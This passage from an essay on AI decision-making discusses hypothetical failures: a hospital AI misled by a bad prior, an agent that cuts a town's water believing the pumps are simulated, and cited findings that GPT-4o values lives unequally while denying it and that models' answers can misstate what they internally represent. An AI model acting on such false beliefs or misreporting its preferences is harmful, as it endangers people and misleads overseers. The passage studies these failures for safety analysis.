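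This resembles a quantilizer, since both start from a distribution of ordinary actions, but nothing here limits the increase in an action's probability to a fixed factor. The reward comes from how people or programs scored answers during training, so a prediction of 8 billion deaths doesn't affect it unless the scorers took the prediction seriously. The formula describes what training favours, and a trained model need not represent the reward as its goal.

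Nobody has proved that a language model values every life equally, and the choices a model makes may be evidence that it doesn't. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. To prove that a model values lives equally, someone would first have to identify which part of the network, if any, is the utility function. So no current language model is like the hospital AI, which combines guaranteed good values with a disastrous prior.

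### What could carry over

A trained system can still act on false beliefs about its situation. Suppose an AI agent believes the water supply it controls is simulated, but the pumps are real. It might cut off a town's water to see what happens, without wanting to hurt anyone or calculating expected values. As with the hospital AI, telling it that the pumps are real would be enough to stop it.

A system could perform well elsewhere and still make such a mistake. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) argues that even a superintelligent system could have a stable flaw that causes obviously bad decisions in rare situations and almost no trouble otherwise. The false theory about the register is such a flaw, because it makes no difference until the count approaches the mark. Casper's argument shows that these flaws are possible, but not how common they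 would be.

Mistakes may also develop while an agent works. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' beliefs lose coherence over long interactions, so short tests can miss failures that appear late. It also finds that a model's internal representations can be more accurate than its answers. Engineers who asked the water-supply agent whether the pumps were real might therefore get the wrong answer even if the network contained the right one.

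The hospital calculation could recur more directly if people ask an AI to compare risks by expected deaths. The results from the 20-toss game suggest that many models would do the multiplication correctly. But a language model has no complexity prior to supply the probability, so it might write "one in a million" simply because people often use that phrase for something very unlikely. Multiplying that probability by 8 billion lives gives 8,000 expected deaths, enough to outweigh 1,000 patients. If the model writes out its reasoning, an engineer can at least see the figure and ask where it came from.
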